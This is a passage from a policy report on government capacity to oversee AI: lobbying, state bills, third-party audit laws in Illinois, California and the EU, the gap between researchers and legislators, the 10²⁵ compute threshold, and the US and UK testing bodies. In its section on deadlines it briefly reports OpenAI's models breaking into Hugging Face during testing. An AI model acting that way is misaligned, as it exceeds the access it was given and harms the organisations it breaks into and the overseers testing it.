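Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people had lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring, and unions, universities and advocacy groups did the rest. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter regulation. Their count gives a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same weight as one who worked on nothing else. The growth may also be partly due to lobbyists becoming more willing to write "AI" on their forms.

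Companies lobby where they have a lot to gain or lose, so heavy lobbying on AI does not show that Congress is short of advice. Only the federal budget, taxes and health had more lobbyists, and Congress has an agency, the Congressional Budget Office, to advise it on the budget. A member who hears a company's claim about the budget can ask that agency to check it. But for a claim about an AI model's capabilities, the nearest equivalent is a team at the Government Accountability Office that covers all of science.

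Staffers who refused to meet AI companies would be worse informed. But according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), academics told the Associated Press that lobbyists gain an advantage over impartial groups by presenting these meetings as education. Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can explain "what they're not being told".

Legislatures get some of their technical advice from outside groups. Stanford HAI runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff, and the Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers. The network's programme includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, so some of the advice comes from the industry.

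### More than a thousand state bills

State legislators must judge many of the same claims, but GAO's team does not work for them. In 2026, Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills from 48 states, an average of 28 per state. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives a lower total for 2025, 589, because it counts only bills about the private sector.

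Nearly 100 of the about 600 bills in 2024 became law. Someone should still read the others, because legislators have to decide which to reject. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from the Free State Foundation, a think tank sceptical of regulation, says legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits. A supporter of the bills could make the same point and ask for more advisers instead of fewer laws.

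The need for staff is smaller than it looks from the number of bills. At two days per bill, a technically literate adviser would need 56 days to review the average state's 28 bills, about a quarter of a working year. The two-day figure is a guess, however, and the workload is uneven. New York considered 76 bills in 2025 on the five most common topics alone, according to AEI's *More than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. Some sessions last only a few months, so one adviser might have to review most of the bills at once.

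A state could reduce this work by using analysis that someone else has paid for, as Austria does. OTA published its reports and GAO publishes its assessments, so an adviser in any state can read them for free.

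## Private auditors, contractors and expert panels as substitutes for staff

Several governments now plan to enforce AI law using outside auditors, academics and contractors instead of hiring enough specialists to examine frontier developers themselves. How well this works depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone in government can tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Illinois: the company hires its own auditor

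Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires some frontier AI developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the law, including whether they have followed their own published safety frameworks. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York also have laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

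The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes one year's audit can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act names no body to license or inspect auditors, and its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers. The company normally removes trade secrets and security details from the state's copy of the audit report, so an official who suspects the auditor missed something may be unable to see the relevant part of the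 report.

The state also keeps several technical tasks. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency must review reports of critical safety incidents, which developers have to send within 72 hours. It will receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and must decide whether any federal rules are equivalent to the state's own. Developers pay proportional shares of the agency's costs, so the number of funded posts need not depend on the state budget, but the agency still has to find people to fill them.

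Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that Illinois's audit law describes a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms can check a company against written controls but have not yet combined that method with knowledge of frontier models. Specialist evaluation organisations have that knowledge, but they normally test models rather than certify compliance. Both authors co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a commercial interest in seeing that profession created.

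They also claim that many evaluators are ineligible because they have research relationships with the developers. This claim goes further than the law, which bars financial interests but expressly allows payment for the audit. A joint research project would not automatically disqualify an evaluator, though owning a share in the developer would.

### California: a list of auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that cover part of what Illinois left out. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their staff's qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons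 such as a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

The state therefore needs fewer people to test models, but it still needs some who can judge the testers. An official deciding whether a proposed benchmark measures the risk in question needs at least the second level of skill. The law provides outside help through working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rival companies may expose weaknesses in each other's proposals, but they all benefit if the audits are easy to pass.

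Earlier versions of the bill would have given the state more expertise of its own. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version that would have created a commission to write standards for auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the amendments, shows that legislators dropped the commission and a power to charge verifiers fees. The signed law provides no money for the work.

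An early version of the bill also gave companies a strong reason to hire a verifier. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the signed law, a court may consider an audit but does not have to accept its conclusion. This protects the public when a weak auditor certifies a careless company. It also reduces demand for audits, because companies do not have to use the system, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes as voluntary.

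The second law, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or carry out audits of the controls that companies need to comply with California's AI laws. They pay an annual fee and submit their certifications, methods and a description of their services, but do not have to take an exam. The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint and can then remove the auditor from the registry, but the law does not provide for routine inspections.

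The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their profession's own standards, it considers them to have met its requirements for independence and for the specialised knowledge an audit needs. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them, so it might have to decide whether an accountant misread a test of a model's hacking ability.

California's rules also show how independence can conflict with expertise. An auditor may not assign someone to a company that employed them in the past 12 months on the work under audit. This excludes some of the most useful candidates, because recent employees know a developer's systems best. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators removed that rule. Its removal makes auditing more attractive as a career, but an auditor who hopes for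 a job at the company has a reason not to offend it.

### Europe: the regulator chooses the experts

The AI Act lets the European Commission choose outside experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission may appoint members of its scientific panel, who must be independent of AI providers, as well as other experts, including contractors.

An evaluator appointed by the regulator has less reason to please the developer than one in Illinois. The panel's main limit is time. If each of its 60 members worked 20 days a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would provide 1,200 days, or the work of five or six full-time officials. They would have to work far more than that to match a dedicated testing team. The panel helps more by widening the range of expertise, because an office with 38 safety staff cannot employ a specialist in every field.

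According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU also relies on the providers of most high-risk systems to assess their own compliance, and the AI Act requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Providers also decide which risk category their systems belong in. The paper cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

For the most capable models, the code of practice lets developers choose evaluation methods they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art" and justify the choice. The Office therefore doesn't have to write a test for every model, but its staff must judge each justification separately, which is harder than checking whether a company passed a prescribed test.

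### Federal plans in the United States

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the federal testing centre CAISSI (called CAISI when the draft was written) would license and oversee the private verifiers. Every frontier company would need a licensed verifier but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The centre is better qualified than a state emergency agency to judge a verifier because its technical staff are thought to be among the strongest in Washington, Transformer reports. The draft has little chance in the current Congress because most Democrats oppose its limits on state laws. Transformer suggests that legislators could revive the licensing plan separately after the midterm elections.

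In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but the accord is not legally enforceable. It may encourage companies to hire auditors before any law requires it, though a company could ignore an unwelcome audit without penalty.

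| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No named body |
| California SB 813 | Any company that wants an audit | The company | The Government Operations Agency, which can end a designation |
| California AB 1405 | The company | The company, while auditors pay for the registry | The same agency after a complaint, or the accountancy board |
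| AI Act, outside experts | The European Commission | The European Commission | The AI Office |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Probably the developer | The federal testing centre |
| White House accord | The company | Probably the company | Nobody with legal powers |

In the American schemes, developers choose their own auditors. A legislature could instead charge developers a fee and have an official assign the auditors, which would require few new government posts. Illinois already charges developers for its administrative costs, so it has a way to collect the fee.

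### A self-regulating body or a new agency?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that the AI industry have its own regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

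Such a body could help with recruitment by setting its own salaries and raising money from its members without waiting for Congress. It could also employ evaluators permanently, so they would not depend on one developer for their next contract.

Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because the government backs it. FINRA enforces federal securities laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and approves its work. AI has no comparable federal law or agency. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision. A private AI regulator would therefore still need a public agency with enough expertise to overrule it.

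Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency with powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that frontier models depend on markets for data and cloud computing that the United States never properly regulated, so rules for a few AI developers would miss many of the harms. They also cite the government's improvisation in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks, whereas an agency with a statute would have had to act under published rules.

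But a broad agency would need many more experts than the existing testing centre, in more subjects, and would face the same federal pay limits unless Congress exempted it. Its size could help with one complaint among federal technologists, that they have few chances of promotion, because an agency with hundreds of technical posts could offer them a career that a team of ten cannot. Building an agency of that size would take years, so it is a poor answer to a shortage of evaluators in 2028.

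### Does outsourcing ease the shortage?

Using private auditors could reduce the number of specialists a government needs. Suppose eight developers each need an annual audit that takes ten specialists three months. The government would need 20 full-time specialists to do all the audits itself. If private auditors did them and two officials spent a month reviewing each report, the reviews would take just over one person-year. The government could also repeat two audits itself to check the auditors' work, which would take another five person-years. It would then need about six specialists instead of 20.

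The government's shortage becomes much smaller, but the country as a whole now needs 26 specialists, because officials repeat some of the auditors' work. Whether those people can be found depends on the kind of shortage. In the earlier model, the agency with a low pay cap could attract only 40 of 500 qualified people. A private auditor that pays more could recruit some of the other 460, and it is unaffected by a hiring freeze or a citizenship rule. Where only 40 qualified people exist, outsourcing moves them from one employer to another. It could also worsen the government's shortage, because auditors with more money would try to hire its staff.

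Private evaluators are also scarce. A regulator that hired the non-profit METR would get an experienced team, but developers and other governments would want the same 30 people. Higher pay might eventually persuade more researchers to become evaluators, but the Illinois audits start less than 18 months after the law was signed.

The Illinois audits may be easier to staff than they sound. The auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, and can often do so from records and interviews without running tests. Accountants and lawyers could do much of this work with help from a few specialists, so outsourcing would draw on a much larger pool of people. However, a company can pass by faithfully following a weak safety framework. Finding out what the model can do would still take evaluators, and the act does not require auditors to have them run new tests.

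The government also needs people who can read audit results. California's AB 1405 makes this easier by requiring auditors to state what they did not assess and where they lacked access or evidence. An official with the first level of skill can ask about these stated gaps. The government needs its own specialists to notice gaps that the auditor left out or to repeat a suspicious test. Those specialists will want work beyond reviewing other people's reports. Repeating a sample of audits would give them such work and give auditors a reason to be careful.

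## What surveys and interviews show about the gap between AI researchers and policy professionals

A government that employs people who can check an auditor's work may still act badly on their advice, because the lawyers and legislators who receive it may understand it differently from the specialists who wrote it. Researchers and pollsters have questioned both groups about AI but have rarely asked them the same questions, and policymakers are much harder to reach.

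### Who answered, and what they said

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine learning researchers in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Respondents rated the importance of most governance problems, such as data privacy and mass surveillance, at about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Their top priorities overlapped heavily with those of the American public in a 2018 survey.

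AI researchers and the public disagreed more about whom to trust. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, while the public rated theirs at 1.56. The researchers gave the United Nations 1.74 and the public gave it 1.06. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so the results probably underrepresent researchers at the companies that build frontier models.

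US state legislators answered far less often. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 offices, or about 2%, replied. The sample resembled legislators as a whole in sex and length of service but had a larger share of Republicans. It may also have had a larger share of people interested in AI, which is harder to check. Many questions came from an earlier survey of experts and the public, so the legislators' answers could be compared directly with those of experts, but the paper mainly compares Democrats with Republicans.

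In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They found that 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to learn about AI.

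British legislators were no more confident. In *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll for Appraise, a network for AI policy and advocacy professionals, 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports a YouGov poll of more than 100 MPs for Appraise, in which 6% believed existing regulators had the right skills. Hale's *The next few months and years will be pivotal* reports research by the consultancy Teneo, which found that most technology workers were not sure MPs understood what AI does.

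Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a more recent, anonymous survey of the Ohio legislature, which 40 members answered in March 2026. Most of them used AI in their legislative work, but there was still confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so.

These polls measure respondents' confidence, which is a poor guide to their knowledge. A legislator who has never heard that developers can improve a model after training won't feel uninformed about it. Asking respondents to find the flaw in a company's claim would reveal more about what they know.

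Interviews can go deeper than surveys, but they reach fewer people. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists about AI in British public services between June and August 2025. *Regulating Reality* (2025), on AI-generated media, draws on interviews with ten policymakers from North America and Europe. Both studies found some participants through referrals from earlier ones, which favours people who already talk to researchers. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of committee reports from US states, used no interviews because state officials were difficult to recruit.

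### The same word with two meanings

The two groups define AI differently. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, ran two surveys, of 98 and 86 AI researchers, and compared the answers with 40 policy documents. In the second survey, 66% of the researchers preferred to define AI by how well a system reasons or achieves its goals. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in the documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

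Companies and campaign groups wrote some of those documents, so they are an imperfect guide to what officials think. But the difference can affect which systems a law covers. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers use AI, while earlier work found that city government employees did not class them as AI. A law that defines AI as machines that imitate people might not cover these readers.

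Other common words cause similar trouble. The meanings below are typical, and neither group uses them consistently.

| Word | What a researcher often means | What a lawyer or legislator often means |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How likely a harm is and how bad it would be | In the AI Act, a category that decides which duties apply |
| Safety | Whether a system is reliable and does what its operator intends | Whether a product injures people |
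| Bias | A systematic error, measured with a chosen statistic | Unfair treatment of a group that the law protects |
| Explainable | Having a method to trace what led to an output | Coming with reasons that the person affected can understand and challenge |

Researchers can also disagree with one another. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The two surveys defined safety differently, which may explain some of the rise.

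In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The first version required companies to show that their tools were free of bias. Jacobson and colleagues report that this requirement met political objections and doubts about whether anyone could verify that a tool was unbiased.

A hypothetical example shows why those doubts were reasonable. Suppose the software assesses 100 people from each of two groups, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would reoffend if released. The software flags 50 people in group A, of whom 40 would reoffend, and 20 in group B, of whom 16 would. In both groups, 80% of the people flagged would reoffend and the software flags 80% of those who would reoffend, so an engineer could fairly call it unbiased.

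A defence lawyer would look at how often the software flagged people who would not have reoffended. It flagged 10 of 50 such people in group A, or 20%, and 4 of 80 in group B, or 5%, so they were four times as likely to be flagged in group A. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make all three of these percentages equal across the groups, so a law that demands software "free of bias" has to specify which one matters.

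Idaho's legislators dropped the requirement and passed a bipartisan transparency bill. It opens the documents behind such tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. For a simple scoring tool, the documents can show how much weight each factor carries. The same rule would reveal much less about a language model, because someone could read all its billions of parameters (the numbers set during training) without learning why it gave a particular answer.

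### The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Lawyers chose the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, a technical measure that many engineers object to. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but runs at 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An official can check this against the company's records of chips and running time.

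A second way to estimate the figure is to use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵, operations. If the two estimates differ widely, the official has reason to ask why.

Engineers object that the threshold is a poor measure of what a model can do, and that it gets worse each year. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations at first would take an eighth of that after three years, well below the threshold. The rule would then miss some models that matter, while companies with bigger budgets would exceed the threshold with models that had become ordinary. The threshold also ignores extra reasoning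 after training, which adds to the problem.

A rule for models that "could substantially help an amateur break into a bank" describes the danger better than a numerical threshold, but the company and the regulator would first have to agree on a test. A company that wanted to escape the rule would have a reason to test its model badly, and no company could know whether the rule applied until it had finished training. A court can decide much more easily whether a number exceeds 10²⁵.

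Some engineers overlook that crossing the threshold only begins the legal process. The company must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. Lawyers use "systemic risk" as the legal label for a model that must meet extra requirements, but an engineer may read it as a claim that someone has measured a danger.

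Lawyers can overlook how much these exceptions depend on technical staff, who have to notice that a small model is unusually capable and interpret the evidence before the Commission changes the threshold. The threshold lets experts spend less time on easy cases and more on the exceptions, but an office without enough experts would in practice be left with a fixed number that goes out of date.

Even the arithmetic is less certain near the threshold. If the chips in the example ran at 35% to 45% of their top speed, the total after 29 days would be between 8.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵, so it could be above or below the threshold. An official who knows this will ask for logs of the chips' actual speed before accepting an estimate.

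### What counts as evidence

Scientists use evidence to find out what is true, but officials also need evidence that will stand up in court. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a legally defensible record. An engineer who finds her paper cited in a federal rule might therefore wrongly conclude that she had influenced the rule.

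However, Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. In Tran and colleagues' own collection of comments on AI, the research that people cited was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which are papers posted online before review. Officials who accepted only peer-reviewed work would discard about half of this research, but if they gave preprints the same weight, they would rely partly on claims that no reviewer had checked.

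People who say they want "evidence-based" AI policy can mean different things. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites both a proposal by academics for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" and an article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". Deciding what to do before the evidence arrives is harder than agreeing that policy should be based on it.

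Researchers may be more comfortable leaving open the question of when to regulate AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the views of about 250 AI researchers on regulating any AI that had experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rejected never regulating it (−1.17) but were almost neutral about regulating now (−0.09) and about regulating once such systems exist or are close (−0.10). Of the state legislators who answered Jacobson and colleagues, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait.

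That question concerned AI in general, so the answers are not directly comparable. The difference may also come from the job, since researchers can report that the evidence is inconclusive but legislators have to vote for or against. Officials do admit uncertainty when they don't have to decide. For example, about a quarter of the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict.

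### Deadlines, secrecy and careers

In September 2026 The Indian Express carried a New York Times report based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. Because it is journalism, the reporters chose whom to quote and did not ask everyone the same questions. Several of those quoted said governments move more slowly than AI. Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on AI policy in government, said governments think in "years, not weeks or months". Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said legislators could not have imagined today's AI when they adopted the AI Act in 2024.

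Researchers and policy professionals may also disagree about when a model becomes a concern. For an engineer, a model can be dangerous as soon as it can act, even during a test. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. According to the Times report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, which left regulators in a legal grey area.

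Academic surveys of officials can take years to publish. Jacobson and colleagues sent out their survey in December 2021 and published the results in January 2026. Hatz and colleagues collected their last answers in 2023 and published in 2025. Most of the recent figures on what American officials think about AI therefore reflect answers given before current models existed.

AI researchers expect to publish their work, although they accept limits. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model, and 59% wanted institutions to review research for possible harm before publication. A regulator must protect the trade secrets of the companies it supervises, and it may need to keep a dangerous finding confidential until the company has fixed the problem. A scientist who joins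 a regulator may therefore be unable to show her best work to future employers.

Academic careers offer little reward for policy work. *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration* (2024) argues that journals and conferences in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, have not always recognised work that combines the field's methods with policy expertise. It also finds little public guidance on writing useful policy recommendations, which makes it seem that researchers can learn this only by getting to know policymakers. People who live far from a capital city have fewer chances to do so.

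According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), machine learning's leading conference now invites position papers on policy topics, including privacy, copyright and regulation. Researchers can therefore earn a publication by writing about regulation, but they still get no similar credit for spending weeks helping an official redraft a clause.

### What translators do

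Translating between AI researchers and policy professionals takes more than simple language. In the Idaho case, a translator would first have asked legislators which mistake worried them more, holding a harmless person or releasing a dangerous one. She could then have found the statistic that measures it and drafted a requirement companies could meet, such as publishing the rate of wrongful flags for each group. She would also have had to tell the engineers that a law needs one fixed measure, even if they would rather choose one for each project.

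AISI's strategy advisers do similar work for ministers, and fellows can do it in a legislator's office. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of science policy that helps describe the role. An "honest broker" widens a decision-maker's choices, while an "issue advocate" narrows them towards a preferred policy.

Legislators may not always know whether an academic is speaking as a neutral expert or as an advocate. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, both parties ranked academics second on average among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. When Colorado debated facial recognition in 2022, six academics testified and all of them supported restrictions. They may well have been right, but if academics always appear on one side, the other party will probably stop treating them as neutral.

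### What training has been shown to change

Legislators and their staff want more expertise and training. The Brennan Center cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important" but only 24% were "very satisfied" with their access. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, Zambia's parliament surveyed all its members and staff before starting AI training, and 92% asked for continuous training. The parliament could repeat the survey afterwards to measure progress, but people's ratings of their own understanding may rise faster than their actual understanding.

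Two experiments with US state legislators suggest that information has some effect. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) found that expert information about AI policy raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with a control group, while stories raised it by 34%. Engagement shows that legislators paid attention, but not that they learned anything. The effect was larger in more professional legislatures, so expert material may do least for legislators with the weakest support.

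The political scientist Adam Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a southern state and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. This let him attribute differences in support for the bills to the briefings. The Niskanen Center, which interviewed him, presents the study as an optimistic account of legislators who follow informed expertise. The briefings were short and came from a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of a longer course on AI.

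Courses on AI for legislative staff are common, but there is little evidence of what they achieve. Records of the House Committee on Ethics (2026) include an invitation to an AI seminar that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran for senior congressional staff. Stanford and several think tanks offer similar courses. Attendance lists show who took a course, but not whether they became better at judging companies' claims. An organiser could measure this by admitting a random half of the applicants first and, before the rest take the course, asking both groups to find the errors in the same test report.

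Staff may also break rules they know about. Since 2024, the British government has told civil servants not to put sensitive information into public AI tools. Participants in the study by Lyu and colleagues said that some council staff were secretly pasting internal case notes into such tools. The interviews do not establish how many did this or whether they had seen the guidance, but they suggest that issuing guidance is not enough.

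There is even less evidence about teaching policy to engineers. The closest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that researchers familiar with AI safety were more likely to support reviewing papers for harm before publication. Studying safety may have changed their minds, or people who already worried about harm may have chosen to study safety.

### Is the gap really about politics?

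Better translation between AI researchers and policy professionals will not help much if they understand each other but want different things. Some evidence suggests that disagreements over AI policy can arise this way. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans in local government expected broadly similar effects from AI but differed on what to do about them. If a lack of knowledge caused the disagreement, the parties would probably differ more about the effects.

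Colorado's record is harder to interpret. In 2021, a bill on insurers' use of AI passed the legislature on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill on facial recognition won some Republican support, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Those Republicans are unlikely to have learned much about AI in a year, but six academics testified about facial recognition and none had testified about insurance. The bills also affected different industries. Insurers and business groups fought the first, while only two witnesses opposed the second. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of expert testimony from that of industry opposition.

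Technical knowledge is not enough to pass a law in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, and after Anthropic warned in April 2026 about what its Mythos model could do, he and Lori Trahan quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later it had not come to a vote. The New York Times attributed this to heavy lobbying, the coming elections, and members who did not want to restrain an industry that President Trump favours. Some members also wanted to put off the issue because it was technically complicated, so a lack of understanding contributed to the delay.

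According to the same report, European leaders are asking whether to tighten their rules if other countries do not. A specialist can estimate how dangerous a model is, but how much economic cost Europe should accept to reduce that danger is a political decision.

The political explanation goes too far if it treats understanding as irrelevant. Technical understanding has less influence than politics over whether a law passes, but more over whether it works. Idaho's legislators dropped the test for bias partly for political reasons, but the test would have been unworkable even if every member had supported it.

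Politics also affects how much expertise a government tries to acquire. In a 2022 survey of roughly 84 Republican and 43 Democratic state legislators, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Because the sample was small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points, and views may have changed since then. Samuel Hammond told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in Congress generally "but especially on the right". A party with few technical advisers of its own may see government experts as working for the other side, and so see little reason to fund more of them.

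## The US and UK testing bodies compared

Politics also affects how a government uses the experts it already employs. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both test frontier models and have respected technical staff. Neither can order a company to change or withhold a model. But in 2026 they differed greatly in how much influence their work had.

### What two cases can show

The two bodies differ in money, mandate and politics. AISI has roughly six times the budget and over three times the staff of CAISI. CAISI's mandate, as NIST describes it, includes tasks far removed from testing, such as guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI is also part of an administration that has been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the companies the centre tests. Any of these differences could explain why one body has more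 effect than the other, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

Two cases can still refute a general claim. One testing body with good evaluators and little influence is enough to show that hiring good evaluators doesn't always lead to better-informed government decisions about AI.

CAISSI's regular budget has stayed flat, so it does not explain what changed at the centre between the spring and autumn of 2026. Lost staff may explain part of the change. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people have left the centre but does not give a number.

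### Two directors and a halt to publication

The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISSI's director in April 2026. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February because it would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

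It was reasonable to worry that Burns might favour Anthropic, his old employer, since the centre tests its models. Keeping him away from those tests would have removed much of that risk. AISI's leadership includes people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people outside such companies have worked on frontier models, so a government that rejects their former employees has few candidates with that experience left. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had a doctorate in neuroscience and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

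In May, White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The story, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave part of the testing to other agencies. According to the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies also decide which models count as "covered", and the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers.

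Within a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times story describes a dispute inside the administration, in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluations, while other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

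Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank's software could help an attacker. The NSA knows a great deal about such attacks, and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised its expertise in a letter to the White House on 26 June. But he also asked the White House to let CAISSI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers and the centre had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

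The halt was partial. In July the centre published two assessments of Chinese models, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and a joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing voluntary guidance on AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing research.

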